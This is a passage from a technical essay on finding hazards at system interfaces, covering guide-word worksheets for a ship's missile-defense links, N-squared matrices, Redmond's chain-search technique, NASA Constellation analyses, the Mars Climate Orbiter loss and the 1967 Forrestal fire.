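| Subtle incorrect: the command names a different real aircraft | The missile follows the wrong target | Loss of friendly aircraft | The launcher sends the target back, and the operator confirms it on the console | Error control |

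The permission signal in the "commission" row would fill the blank cell from the console to the launcher. The operator could then prevent a launch without relying on the computer. But the signal would also add a new way for the ship's defenses to fail, since a broken permission line would stop every launch. Task 205 of the defense standard requires contractors to look for this kind of side effect.

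The three requirements that change the design also change the matrix. The computer's "ready" message and the console's permission signal each fill a blank cell. The shared clock adds a sixth part, which sends the time to the radar and computer and needs power of its own. The matrix now has 30 cells off the diagonal and 14 flows, so the number of prompts grows from 117 to 182.

### Power, from the power unit to the launcher

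The launcher runs on 28 volts of direct current.

| Guide word and deviation | Effect | Mishap | Safety requirement | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the supply fails | The launcher stops | Ship damage | A battery can run the launcher for 60 seconds | Length of backup supply |
| More: the voltage rises to 40 | The igniter overheats and goes off | Crew injury | The launcher disconnects itself above 32 volts | Upper voltage limit |
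| Less: the voltage falls to 20 | The hatch opens too slowly and the missile hits it | Crew injury | The launcher refuses to fire below 24 volts | Lower voltage limit |
| As well as: electrical noise travels along the supply | The launcher treats the noise as a command | Crew injury | Noise on the supply stays below half a volt | Noise limit |
| Part of: the electronics have power but the hatch motor does not | The launcher accepts a command with its hatch closed | Crew injury | The launcher fires only if both supplies are working | List of supplies |
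| Reverse: someone swaps the positive and negative wires during a repair | The electronics catch fire | Crew injury | The plug fits only one way | Connector |
| Other than: the launcher gets alternating current | The electronics overheat | Crew injury | Supplies of each type have different plugs | Type of current |
| Omission: the power drops out for a tenth of a second | The launcher restarts and loses a "hold" instruction | Loss of friendly aircraft | The launcher always restarts in "hold" | Longest interruption |
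| Commission: the power comes on during servicing | The hatch closes on a technician | Crew injury | Technicians can lock the supply off | States and modes |
| Early: the igniter gets power before the electronics that control it | The igniter goes off | Crew injury | The igniter's supply comes on two seconds after the electronics' supply | Start-up order |
| Late: the launcher gets power after the computer | The computer finds no launcher and marks it as broken | Ship damage | The computer keeps checking for 30 seconds | Start-up time |
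| Coarse incorrect: the voltage is obviously wrong | As for "more" and "less" | As for "more" and "less" | No new requirement | None |
| Subtle incorrect: the power unit's meter reads 28 volts when the supply is at 23 | The operator does not know that the launcher can't fire | Ship damage | The launcher measures its own voltage and reports it | Measurement accuracy |

Most of these fields have no obvious place in the Navy's forms for interface requirements and design descriptions. Davies (2020) finds that the two forms give good guidance for software and communications interfaces but fall short in other engineering disciplines. They also don't explain how to derive the specification they require. The launcher's power limits would need an electrical ICD, and a team working only from the software documents might skip the whole worksheet.

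### From worksheets to hazards

The 117 prompts produce fewer than 117 hazards. Some reveal no new hazard, like "coarse incorrect" for the power supply, and others share one. For example, a late track, a missing update, a slow update rate and a fast clock can all leave the computer with an out-of-date position for the aircraft. The team could treat these as four causes of one hazard: the launcher is free to fire while the computer is using an out-of-date position.

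In Redmond's example of a hazard report, each entry lists the part, how it fails, the hazard, and the hazard's effect. It also gives a risk rating based on severity and probability, a recommended action, and a second risk rating that assumes someone has carried out the action. For a late track, the second rating would depend on how reliably the computer rejected old tracks.

Redmond also ranks the actions by the order of preference in the 2000 edition of the defense standard. Designing out the hazard comes first, followed by safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. A plug that fits only one way removes the danger of reversed wires, while a cutoff at 32 volts is a safety device that could fail. The console's alarm for a silent radar is weaker still, because it depends on the operator responding.

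### When a field is missing

Without a maximum age for track data, the team can't determine whether a track is late. If a track is two seconds old, they can calculate how far the aircraft has moved, but they can't tell whether the radar's output violates the interface agreement or the computer was required to handle data that old.

Other fields affect different guide words. If the document gives no update rate, the team can't recognize "less" or "omission", because it doesn't know how many updates to expect. Without a range of possible values, it can't separate errors that the computer would catch from those it would miss. If the document doesn't list the radar's modes, the team may never think of simulated tracks. The team can still partly answer some prompts, such as "none". It can work out that the ship would be undefended if the radar went silent, but not how quickly the operator would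 find out.

A prompt that the team can't answer may look like one that revealed no hazard, since both leave an empty row. The worksheet should therefore record "unknown" separately from "no hazard", and each unknown should become a void in the ICD. Lalli and colleagues recommend setting the due date for missing data by when its absence would start to affect the other side of the interface, allowing time to process the change. They also recommend sending monthly reports on open voids to everyone responsible for the interfaces.

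### What the matrix adds to a block diagram

A block diagram shows parts as boxes and flows as arrows. It can show the same nine flows as the ship's matrix, often in more detail. The Vitech help page for the undirected matrix says that block diagrams have more technical detail and style, but that the matrix is simpler and clearer.

The matrix's main advantage for hazard analysis is that it has a cell for every possible flow. A block diagram shows nothing where an arrow is missing, so a reviewer has to think of the connection before asking about it. In the ship's matrix, the reviewer has 11 blank cells to check. Lalli and colleagues use both tools, first the block diagram to define the flow of data through the system, then the matrix to help develop the interfaces.

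The rows and columns also show which parts depend on which. The power unit's row is full, so a single failure there could disable every other part. The computer's column is also full, so it relies on all four other parts. The computer both sends flows to and receives them from the launcher and the console, so an error could circulate between them. For example, the launcher could report "ready" with its hatch closed, and the computer could respond with a launch command.

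### Pairs, but not chains, sequences or modes

The matrix includes only the parts that someone has put on the diagonal. The ship's compass is missing, although the computer needs the ship's heading to interpret the radar's bearings. Vitech's tools can show external inputs and outputs alongside the matrix, so the compass could appear there if someone remembered to add it. Vitech's undirected matrix also leaves out interfaces at lower levels of the design.

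Each cell covers one pair of parts, but a mishap can involve more than two. Suppose the power drops briefly, the radar restarts with the wrong time, the computer accepts an old track as new, and the launcher fires at a friendly aircraft. The matrix lists the three links in this chain in separate cells. The power unit can affect the launcher directly, through the computer, through the radar and computer, or through the console and computer. A reviewer who reads only the cell between the power unit and the launcher sees only the direct route.

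Redmond notes that HAZOP does not consider failures that involve several events and can take a lot of time and effort. A system with 50 parts has 2,450 cells off the diagonal. If one in ten held a single flow, analysts would have 3,185 prompts to work through before they looked for chains. Redmond considers this kind of manual analysis uneconomical for a system of systems, and wrote software to search for the chains automatically.

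The matrix also does not show the order of events, so a reader cannot tell from the two cells that the fire command has to come before the launch command. A team can catch some errors of order with "early" and "late" if the interface document gives the correct sequence. NASA's guidance for systems engineers lists timing analysis and state analysis as separate tools from the N-squared diagram. A timing diagram could show how long the computer waits for the launcher's hatch to open, and a state diagram could show what the launcher does if the command arrives before then.

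Finally, one matrix cannot show how the flows change between modes. In training, the radar sends simulated tracks and the launcher should receive no launch commands. During maintenance, a technician might connect a laptop to the launcher, adding a part and several flows that do not exist in combat. The team could draw a separate matrix for each mode, but would still need to examine the switches between modes. If the radar returned to live operation a few seconds before the computer did, the computer could treat a real attack as part of the exercise.

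## Case studies from missile defense and a crewed spacecraft

Redmond used a simplified model of US missile defense to test the program that searches for chains of faults. NASA engineers took another approach on Constellation, a project to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, the Moon and eventually Mars. They began with what the combined spacecraft had to do, then looked at the parts. Both methods found interface hazards, but nobody measured how many either one missed.

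### One model for each system

In Redmond's technique, engineers model each system separately by its inputs, outputs and mishaps. They leave out its internal workings because a full model of a system such as an Aegis destroyer, a warship with its own radar and missiles, would cost too much for a safety program.

The engineers first list the messages the system receives and sends, which they can take from its interface design descriptions (IDDs) and the network specification. They apply each guide word to each input and ask whether the resulting fault could cause a mishap in this system or corrupt one of its outputs. Then they ask which outputs could go wrong because of a failure inside the system. In a model of the fire-control computer, for example, they would record that a wrong incoming track can produce a wrong launch command. At this stage, they ignore whether any other system could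 send the wrong track.

A separate table shows which systems can connect. It resembles an N-squared matrix, except that each cell records how many systems of each type can connect (such as one to one or one to many) rather than what passes between them.

The last step joins the models and searches backward from a mishap. The search finds the faulty input that could cause the mishap, then any connected system with a matching faulty output, and continues until it reaches an internal failure. Because each model is independent of the others, engineers who add a system need only write one new model and rerun the search.

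### The missile defense trial

The Ballistic Missile Defense System links sensors, command centers and weapons to shoot down ballistic missiles. Redmond modeled 11 types of system within it, including the Aegis destroyer, an airborne laser, two kinds of radar and several interceptor missiles. The systems exchanged seven kinds of message, such as "target track" and "fire", over a network or by voice.

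The program found 364 interface hazards. A hand count of the links in the thesis's data gives the same total, with 87 hazards passing directly from one system to another and 277 passing through a command center. Each hazard is a route from one of 23 faulty outputs to one of 35 mishaps, so many differ only in which sensor was wrong or which weapon fired. Redmond recommends grouping similar hazards so that every type gets attention.

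One of the chains joins three systems:

| System | Fault coming in | Result | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne laser | None: the failure is internal | It reports a target that does not exist | Remote |
| Command center | A false report of a target | It orders a radar to track the target | Probable |
| Sea-based radar | An unintended order to track | Its radiation harms someone nearby | Occasional |

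The laser aircraft, which carries infrared sensors to detect missile launches, could send a false report that leads a command center to order the radar to track a target. That unintended order could expose a person in front of the radar's antenna to radiation. Engineers working on the aircraft would have little reason to think about a technician beside a radar at sea.

Redmond estimated the likelihoods on the defense standard's five-level scale, from "frequent" to "improbable". The thesis provides four tables for combining them. The combined rating for this chain is "remote", meaning a chance of between one in a thousand and one in a million over an item's life. The ratings in the thesis fit the most cautious of the four tables, and the next most cautious would make the same chain "improbable".

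The most serious hazard was that a sensor would label a friendly aircraft as a threat and a weapon would destroy it. Redmond thought the Missile Defense Agency had probably already begun to deal with this. The analysis's new finding was the large number of ways it could happen.

Redmond then added a fictional sensor that detects missile launches and reports only to the command center. Its model contained one faulty output, a report of a nonexistent target. The program found 18 more hazards without changes to any other model. The false report could lead the center to send three wrong commands, each of which could cause six mishaps: a network order to track, a network order to fire and a spoken order to fire. All 18 hazards are chains because, in the models, neither the new sensor nor the command center can hurt anyone directly.

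### Matching names

The program links two systems only if their models describe a message in the same words. Redmond warns that engineers could overlook a hazard if they used "Target Location" for one system and "Location of Target" for another. The program would find no match and give no warning, so the result would look the same as if the two systems exchanged nothing. The guide words have to match too, so a fault recorded as "late" in one model would not connect to one recorded as "delayed" in another.

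The trial did not test this condition, because one person wrote all 11 models using a single list of message names. On a real program, the models might come from 11 contractors. An ICD would help them, since both sides of an interface agree to its identifiers. Developers working separately on two software tools have no such agreement, and could easily call the same quantity "position" in one tool and "location" in the other.

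Identical names can also mislead, because the program does not check whether two systems measure a "target track" in the same way. Redmond classifies such misunderstandings as a different type of hazard, which the technique is not designed to find.

### The growth in combinations

Software can search for chains, but engineers still have to build the models, and the work grows quickly when a mishap requires several faults at once. For example, if a missile hits a friendly building only when both its target track and its target type are wrong, engineers have to consider the two faults together to find the hazard.

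Redmond describes a system with ten inputs and ten guide words, which has 100 single deviations. For a pair, the second fault must affect one of the nine other inputs, which leaves 90 choices. For a triple, there are 80 choices for the third fault.

| Faulty inputs at once | Count in the thesis | Count if order does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 100 × 90 = 9,000 | 4,500 |
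| Three | 100 × 90 × 80 = 720,000 | 120,000 |

The thesis's figures for pairs and triples count the same combination more than once. "Track late and type wrong" and "type wrong and track late" are the same pair of faults, so the number of pairs should be halved. Three faults can appear in six orders, so the number of triples should be divided by six. For n inputs, g guide words and k simultaneous faults, the number of combinations is n!/(k!(n − k)!) × gᵏ.

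The smaller figures are still too large for a team to handle. At one minute each, 120,000 triples would take 2,000 hours, about a working year, for a single system. Redmond accepts that this makes it very hard to ensure the models are complete. The trial avoided the problem because every link in its data starts from a single faulty input.

### Limits of the trial

The trial supports only the claim that the program can follow links between models once someone has written them. Redmond goes further and concludes that the technique and the program are both effective.

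Redmond inferred the data from each system's role, simplified them to save time, and warned that they might not represent the real systems. Redmond states that this does not affect the validity of the case study. That is a reasonable claim about the program's ability to connect faults, but the case study does not establish whether the 364 hazards exist in the real missile defense system.

The trial also did not test whether IDDs contain enough information for the technique. IDDs could list the messages and their formats, but they might not describe how the command center reacts to a false report.

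The data have gaps. Only two of the 13 guide words appear, "commission" and "subtle incorrect", so no late, missing or incomplete message leads to a hazard. All five types of sensor system can misreport their own location to the command center, but in the models this error has no effect. In a real system, a radar that reported the wrong location for itself could also report the wrong position for every aircraft or missile it tracked.

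The search was also partial. The program checked every combination that fitted a few basic patterns instead of building the backward tree that the technique calls for. The total of 364 omits faults passed directly between two systems of the same type, such as two destroyers, although the connection table allows them and the same data give eight. It also omits chains through two command centers.

Redmond proposes that a full search could stop at a certain chain length, because each added link should make a chain less likely and every remaining hazard should then be "improbable". Only the most optimistic of the thesis's four tables supports this. In the other three, "remote" combined with "frequent" remains "remote", and in the two most cautious, so does "remote" combined with "probable". A long chain can therefore stay above the lowest rating, and an analyst who stopped early could miss it.

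Above all, Redmond had no independent list of the system's hazards to compare with the results, and no second team analyzed the same systems by hand. The 364 hazards could therefore be most of the real system's hazards or a small fraction of them.

### What the spacecraft must and must not do

NASA's Constellation program included the Orion crew capsule and the Ares I rocket that would launch it. In *The Integrated Hazard Analysis Integrator*, Morris and Massie define an integrated hazard as an event or condition that several systems, elements or subsystems cause or control. This is broader than an interface hazard because it includes a danger that arises entirely inside one part if the protection against it is in another.

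In *Analyzing Distributed Functions in an Integrated Hazard Analysis*, Morris and Massie explain how to look for such hazards. Massie led this analysis for Constellation. Engineers first list the functions of the whole spacecraft and assign them to subsystems. They separate functions that must work from functions that must not. When Orion docks with the space station, for example, the latches must close and the thrusters must not push the capsule away.

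A sample docking worksheet lists possible failures under three functions: carrying out the docking procedure, keeping the station in the right configuration, and keeping Orion in the right configuration. The entries include failure to latch, unintended movement of either craft, and unintended release of the docking mechanism. One entry reads "TBD failures", which marks a known gap, much as a void does in an ICD.

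For each function, the engineers then list the controls, the design features or procedures that prevent a hazard or reduce its risk. They use tables, matrices and diagrams to trace each control through the shared systems that support it, such as electrical power and data handling. Suppose Orion had two ways to shut down a thruster, but both used the same power supply. They would look independent on a list of controls, yet one power failure could disable both.

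The engineers also look for single events that could remove most of the controls at once. If the spacecraft can recover automatically, they check that it would recover before the hazard caused harm.

Power and software need special attention because each depends on the other. Software needs electricity, and the power system uses software to find and manage its faults. Morris and Massie recommend tracing each important function through both systems and checking that its backup works if either system fails. They also warn that a power system that switches off equipment to protect itself from overload could create a new danger by switching off several controls for the same hazard at once.

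Constellation's engineers repeated the analysis as the design developed. They were to identify hazards in the first design cycle and their causes by the system definition review. They were then to analyze the controls by the preliminary design review and, by the critical design review, set out how to verify them.

### Functions before component failures

Morris and Massie argue that engineers who start with component failures are often solving the wrong problem. They borrow an idea from the statistician Allyn Kimball, who in 1957 described an "error of the third kind", giving the right answer to the wrong question. A team can show that each component is reliable without showing that the system is safe.

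Their main example is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers work out the effects of each way a component could fail. According to Morris and Massie, this method assumes that the component receives correct inputs, operates in a suitable environment and is not subject to human error. The first assumption excludes many interface hazards from the analysis, since the receiving part may be working correctly on bad data. FMEA can also miss hazards that come from design flaws or from interactions between parts that are working as designed.

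Redmond's trial shows how a hazard analysis can miss a major mishap without a list of functions. Its list of mishaps includes a missile hitting a friendly building and radar harming a person, but not an enemy missile reaching its target. In its models, a missing order to fire has no consequence. The system's purpose is to stop enemy missiles, so a team that began with must-work functions would probably list the failure to stop one early.

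The argument has limits. Morris and Massie give no hazard counts and do not compare teams that used different methods. They present the error of the third kind as a rule of thumb, and they still recommend component analysis as a second step. They accept that a skilled analyst can use a fault tree to discover problems, though they consider it mainly a way to analyze hazards already identified. A list of functions does not show which message could carry a fault, so the team still needs a record of the interfaces.

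### A mismatch between two rocket stages

The clearest result from Constellation was the discovery of a design problem in the Ares I rocket. Its Vehicle Integration team found the problem while looking for integrated hazards, according to *Integrated Safety Analysis Tiers* by Shackelford, McNairy and Wetherholt. The teams for the first and upper stages each had an approved design for their preliminary design reviews, but the two designs were incompatible where the stages joined. The integration team brought engineers together to compare a hybrid of the designs with other options, chose a solution, and took responsibility for the design and stress analysis of the joint.

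This case is stronger evidence than the output of Redmond's program because people looking for hazards between parts changed a real design. But Shackelford and colleagues do not describe the mismatch in detail or mention an ICD for the joint, so the case provides little evidence about whether an ICD would have revealed the problem. Engineers might have found the mismatch anyway when they tried to assemble the stages.

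In a second example, the upper stage supplied its engine with liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. If these arrived in the wrong condition, vapor bubbles could form in the engine and lead to a fire or explosion. Most of the controls for this engine hazard had to be in the stage. Shackelford and colleagues point out that the upper stage's team would have had no need to include those controls if it had considered only hazards to its own equipment.

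This separation led to a dispute over who should write the hazard reports. The integration team could describe the whole hazard but owned no hardware, and it could influence the other teams only by deriving requirements from its analysis. The upper stage's team did not want another team's report to list the controls for its equipment. Duplicating everything in both teams' reports would have made changes hard to track. The teams agreed that the integration report would describe the hazard and cite the upper stage's reports for the controls.

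Some early duplication was useful, however. Shackelford and colleagues say it made each team learn what lay beyond its own boundary and helped prevent gaps. They advise every team to understand at least one level past the interface.

### Hazard records across projects

*The Role and Quality of Software Safety in the NASA Constellation Program* (Layman, Basili and Zelkowitz, 2010), an outside study, examined 154 hazard reports from three of the program's projects. Of the 2,013 causes listed, 601, or about 30 percent, depended on such references because their controls were in a different report. If someone changed one report and not the other, a reader could lose track of what was supposed to prevent the hazard.

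Software could cause the hazard or was part of the protection against it in 49 percent of one project's reports, 67 percent of another's and 70 percent of the third's. Layman and colleagues then checked whether each description of a software cause identified the component at fault, what it did wrong and the effect on the rest of the system. All three were present in 50 percent of the descriptions in the first project, 38 percent in the second and none in the third. The third project's engineers described the effects in detail but often said little more about the cause than that the software failed.

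Such a description is hard to use in an interface review. A reviewer who reads "the tracking software fails", for example, cannot tell which guide word applies. In the second project, engineers also combined the behavior of four or five software components into a single control that was several pages long and had only one verification. Layman and colleagues warn that testers might not check each behavior separately.

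These reports came from individual projects, not from the program-level integrated analysis, and the designs were still preliminary. Some of the missing detail may have come later. But the US government canceled Constellation in 2010, before it had flown a crew, so there are no crewed flights to show which hazards the analysis missed.

Layman and colleagues also had a naming problem like the one in Redmond's technique. The reports had no standard way of marking software, so the researchers searched for words such as "software" and "computers" and for the names of particular components. They say the true number of software-related hazards is probably higher than their count. NASA staff were considering changing the hazard database so that engineers could mark these entries directly.

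## What accidents, defect studies and document reviews show

After an accident, investigators know the hazard and can check whether a complete interface document would have revealed it. Constellation's hazard analysis never had that test. Accidents are a skewed sample, because when a document helps someone remove a hazard, there is no accident to investigate. They still show how interface documents fail, and in one of the best-known cases the document was correct.

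### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built and operated the spacecraft, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) handled navigation. The spacecraft used flywheels to control its orientation. Pressure from sunlight gradually built up momentum in the flywheels, and the spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators needed to know how strong the push was.

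A program on the ground calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a software interface specification required the impulse in newton-seconds, but the program gave it in pound-seconds. The navigation software treated the values as newton-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. For example, it treated an impulse of 10 pound-seconds, which is 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

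Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. The spacecraft's solar panels were all on one side, unlike those of an earlier Mars probe, so sunlight twisted it more. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel this effect, but they later dropped the plan and didn't tell the navigators.

The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometers above Mars. During the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive as low as 80 kilometers. Later calculations with the correct units put its altitude at 57 kilometers. Contact ended on September 23, 1999, and the spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun.

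JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a statement issued soon after the spacecraft was lost, attributed the loss to one team using English units while the other used metric. The teams had agreed on units, and the navigators relied on that agreement, although the statement's wording could suggest that there was none.

A more complete document would therefore not have prevented the units error, although the specification could still have supported a hazard analysis. A reviewer who applied the guide word "subtle incorrect" to the impulse could have seen that a wrong value would change the spacecraft's path without any visible failure, and asked for a test. But NASA's board found no fault tree or other advance analysis of what could go wrong with the mission.

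The board also found little sign that anyone had checked the program against the specification. Nobody seemed to have tested the ground software end to end, and its developers needed more training in why the specification mattered. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because of formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation, so they relied on emails from the contractor about when the thrusters had fired. Within a week of receiving usable files in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong. They had trouble finding the cause because they could only measure the spacecraft's motion toward or away from Earth, and the thrusters mostly pushed it sideways.

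The spacecraft's own software also calculated the effect of each firing, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators learned of this only long after launch. The board thought that comparing these results with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error. An up-to-date N-squared matrix could have helped, since it would have listed the results as a flow from the spacecraft to the ground.

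For the lander still on its way to Mars, the board recommended an audit of all data passing between the two organizations and a table showing how the project would verify every requirement, including those in its ICDs. Under these recommendations, the interface document is something to test the software against. A tool description that stated the right units would need the same check, because the tool might still return values in the wrong units.

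### Errors found before launch

Defect records provide a larger sample than a single accident, which can't show how often interfaces cause trouble. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, NASA spacecraft that explored the outer planets. An error counted as safety-related if its effects could be significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 such errors and Galileo had 122.

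Lutz found that safety-related errors arose most commonly from requirements. A short online summary of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), attributes such errors to documented requirements that differed from what the system needed to work correctly, and to developers misunderstanding how their software interacted with the rest of the system.

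A complete interface document would help much more with the second problem than with the first. Suppose the document for a ship's radar allows tracks to be two seconds old, but the computer needs them within half a second to hit a fast aircraft. The missile will miss even if the radar meets the requirement and the computer accepts every track. The document's timing field is filled in, so checking for missing information would not reveal the problem. A reviewer could find the hazard only by asking how far an aircraft travels in two seconds.

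The Voyager and Galileo sample is also limited to errors that testers noticed, so it provides little evidence about errors that testing missed. The findings could even count in favor of the development process, since engineers caught these errors before launch.

Lutz and Mikulski (2004) later reported, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, that engineers keep discovering requirements during deployment and beyond, especially for complicated, highly interactive or embedded systems. So when Lalli and colleagues say that an ICD should reach 99 percent of its detail near the critical design review, they can only mean 99 percent of the detail that engineers know they need. The remaining gaps include some that nobody has listed as voids.

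### Long documents and neglected interfaces

For a NASA training manual, Lalli and colleagues investigated how US government agencies defined and controlled interfaces. They found that the information needed to control an interface's essential dimensions and tolerances "rarely exceeded 50 percent" of any ICD.

The finding means that at least half of a typical ICD was surplus, not that half of the necessary information was missing. The manual's preface gives no sample size for the figure, so it is best read as a general impression from people who had examined many documents. They considered the surplus a burden because a program has to review and control every detail it puts in an ICD. They expected their approach to cut the paper and data by up to half.

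Surplus detail is a problem for safety reviewers too, because they have to find the age limit for a track among details that don't affect the interface. But shortening the document could remove information they need. Lalli and colleagues judged what was necessary by whether the parts would fit and work together, which is a narrower test than whether they could cause harm. For example, a list of the radar's training modes might look unnecessary to someone checking only that the radar and computer can exchange messages.

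Their definition of an interface covers more than the point where two parts touch. If a piece of equipment has to swing through the space inside another, the ICD may need to define its path. It may also need to describe sound energy that travels between components through the structure. But as with electromagnetic interference, someone has to recognize the effect before the ICD can describe it.

Davies argues that engineers often fail to look at interfaces. In his experience, they leave interfaces until late in a project, give them too little effort, and then blame them when the project fails. He admits that this is a sweeping generalization but thinks there is some truth in it. His survey of the technical literature offers a partial explanation. One systems engineering standard defines interfaces in only seven lines. Another, on its third page, shows a system breakdown with no interfaces,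 and it leaves them until the end of each design stage.

The workload grows faster than such a breakdown suggests. A system with four parts that all connect to each other and to two outside systems has six internal interfaces and eight external ones. Each of the 14 needs agreement between at least two sides, usually with nobody in charge of both. Davies, borrowing a joke from the novelist Douglas Adams, says that engineers then fail to see an interface because they regard it as somebody else's problem.

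His best example for hazard analysis is the arm on the roof of an electric train that collects current from an overhead wire. The point of contact may move at more than 100 miles per hour and slide from side to side, and contact may break briefly. Engineers who consider only the intended flow of electricity will miss the other effects, and by the time they notice them, earlier design choices may have made a solution impossible or too expensive. An accurate list of every intended flow can therefore omit much of what crosses an interface.

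Davies also recommends describing what each side does with an exchange in that side's own specification, not in the interface specification. A safety reviewer would then have to look outside the interface specification for the consequences of a wrong value, as with the narrow ICD that Lalli and colleagues prefer. Davies bases this advice, like his account of project failures, on experience rather than a count of defects.

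### Hazards that interface lists miss

A good list of interfaces should make some hazards visible. Redmond gives the example of two US Air Force F-15s that shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. A radar aircraft had correctly identified the helicopters as friendly, but the F-15 pilots received their identity as unknown. The identity of a radar contact was a flow across a defined interface, the radio link. A team applying the guide word "coarse incorrect" to that flow would have had a good chance of finding the hazard, though Redmond notes that other causes contributed to the accident.

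Other hazards are harder to see this way. Redmond calls misunderstandings interoperability hazards, such as the one over bearings that could point the ship's gun 90 degrees away from its target. A sender may also expect two versions of a system to respond identically when an upgrade has changed how one of them reads the message. An N-squared matrix would show only that a bearing passes between the parts. An interface document could reveal the hazard if it defined zero degrees and listed the versions it covered, and if both sides interpreted those definitions the same way.

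Shared resources can cause hazards when they run short or when two systems are assigned the same part of one. If too many drones operate in one area, they may exceed the available radio capacity, and one could lose contact and become uncontrollable. An automated air traffic system might assign two aircraft to the same airspace, or two merged networks might contain systems with the same address.

The individual interface documents can all be correct in such cases. Suppose three systems share a radio link that can carry 10 megabits per second, and each has an ICD that allows it to send 4. Together the ICDs allow 12, but a reviewer has to add up all three demands to find the problem. Putting the shared link on the diagonal of the N-squared matrix as a part of its own can make this easier, because its column then shows every system that depends on it.

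Reconfiguration hazards appear when a system of systems changes its arrangement. In Redmond's example, a command center puts an interceptor missile into a maintenance state. A second center then detects an enemy missile, takes control of the interceptor without learning its state, and tries to launch it. Both centers may have complete documents for their links to the interceptor. The missing information is about the handover between them, so a reviewer would need to know which center tells the other about the interceptor's state, and when.

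The last class, the proximity hazard, covers effects that travel outside any defined interface, like the radio energy and missile exhaust on the example ship. The system that causes the harm may be working normally, and two identical systems can face different dangers because one is closer to it. A reviewer may therefore need a plan of where the equipment stands as well as a list of what it exchanges. Redmond illustrates this class with the 1967 fire aboard the US aircraft carrier Forrestal, but the Navy's investigation points to a different kind of hazard.

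### The Forrestal fire

Redmond, citing a 1995 NASA report on electromagnetic interference, writes that the Forrestal's radar caused a short circuit in a jet landing on the ship off the coast of Vietnam. The jet released a weapon, which hit an armed and fueled aircraft on deck, and 134 sailors died. The first part of In Compliance Magazine's *Was it the Radar?* (2025) quotes a very similar NASA passage, which adds that poorly connected shielding on the landing jet let the radar signal in.

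The Navy gives the same number of deaths but a different cause. *H-008-6* (Cox, 2017), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, describes an F-4 fighter parked at the back of the deck and preparing to take off. When its pilot switched from external power to the aircraft's own generators, electrical malfunctions ignited a Zuni rocket under the wing. The rocket flew across the deck and hit another aircraft, and the spilled fuel caught fire. Naval Safety Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA 59) Fire* also names a power surge in the parked fighter as the most significant cause.

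The evidence for the Navy's version is strong. Stewart (2004), in *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy Shipboard Damage Control*, reports that the investigating board read about 1,900 statements from 136 people and submitted a report of some 7,500 pages. The pilot testified that the rocket fired just as he switched power. According to the second part of the magazine's article, the deck was full of aircraft waiting to take off, so none could have been landing. The ship's records indicated that the main beams of its two radars pointed forward, away from the fighter.

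The board had to work without the fighter, which the crew had pushed overboard during the fire. Investigators reproduced the surge on other aircraft of the same type, in the field and in a laboratory. A deck camera had been facing forward at the time but had filmed an unexplained flash. In Compliance Magazine reports that the head of the board, Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey, suspected the flash was a reflection in the camera's plastic housing. He had sailors fire a strobe light from different places on the deck until they reproduced the flash from where the fighter's wing had been. Early findings mentioned radar as a threat to consider, but the later tests supported the power surge explanation.

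The fighter was supposed to have six safeguards against an accidental launch. The pilot had to select the weapon, turn on a master switch and press a trigger. A switch on the landing gear doors was meant to prevent firing on deck. The last two were a safety pin in the launcher and a plug that connected the launcher to the aircraft. Crews were supposed to remove the pin and connect the plug only at the catapult, just before takeoff. On the Forrestal they did both before the pilot started the engines. The surge could then jump inside the launcher from the power line to the firing-signal wire, bypassing the cockpit safeguards.

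By Redmond's definitions, the fire was closer to an interface hazard than a proximity hazard, because the surge crossed a plug that engineers had designed to carry power and firing signals between parts. A complete electrical ICD for that plug would have specified the largest surge it could carry and the separation between its power and firing lines. An analyst could have found the hazard by applying "more" to the power or "commission" to the firing signal. The ship's worksheet for launcher power shows a similar result for electrical noise.

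A document alone would not have been enough, however. Investigators found loose or bent pins on other launchers, and salt air corroded the safety pins so they no longer fitted properly. In a later review, a retired admiral reported that the switch behind the safety pin regularly shorted out in tests, often whether or not the pin was in. Interface documents usually describe equipment in good condition, so a reviewer would also need maintenance records to learn about these faults.

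Written procedures also mattered. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* describes the early connection of the plugs on the Forrestal as an unofficial shortcut by the deck crew. According to Cox, the Navy's first board named "poor and outdated doctrinal and technical documentation" as a contributing cause of the accidental launch. Proximity hazards are physically possible, but the fire is better evidence for documenting interfaces than for the limits of documentation.

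The spread of the fire does show one of those limits. The Forrestal was short of modern 1,000-pound bombs and had taken on older ones the day before. Cox reports that firefighters, trained on the modern type, expected to have about ten minutes before a bomb in the flames might explode. The first exploded after 94 seconds and killed almost the entire specialist team. A document about how a bomb attaches to an aircraft could cover its weight and fittings and still leave out how long it survives in a fire. Crews could load the older bombs and launch with them, but the ship's firefighting plan assumed bombs that would survive longer in a fire.

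### When every part meets its specification

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers broken assumptions like these a frequent cause of accidents. In *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes that safe designs often become unsafe when the system or its surroundings change in ways that violate the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. She adds that the hardest problems in building complex systems now arise at the interfaces between components.

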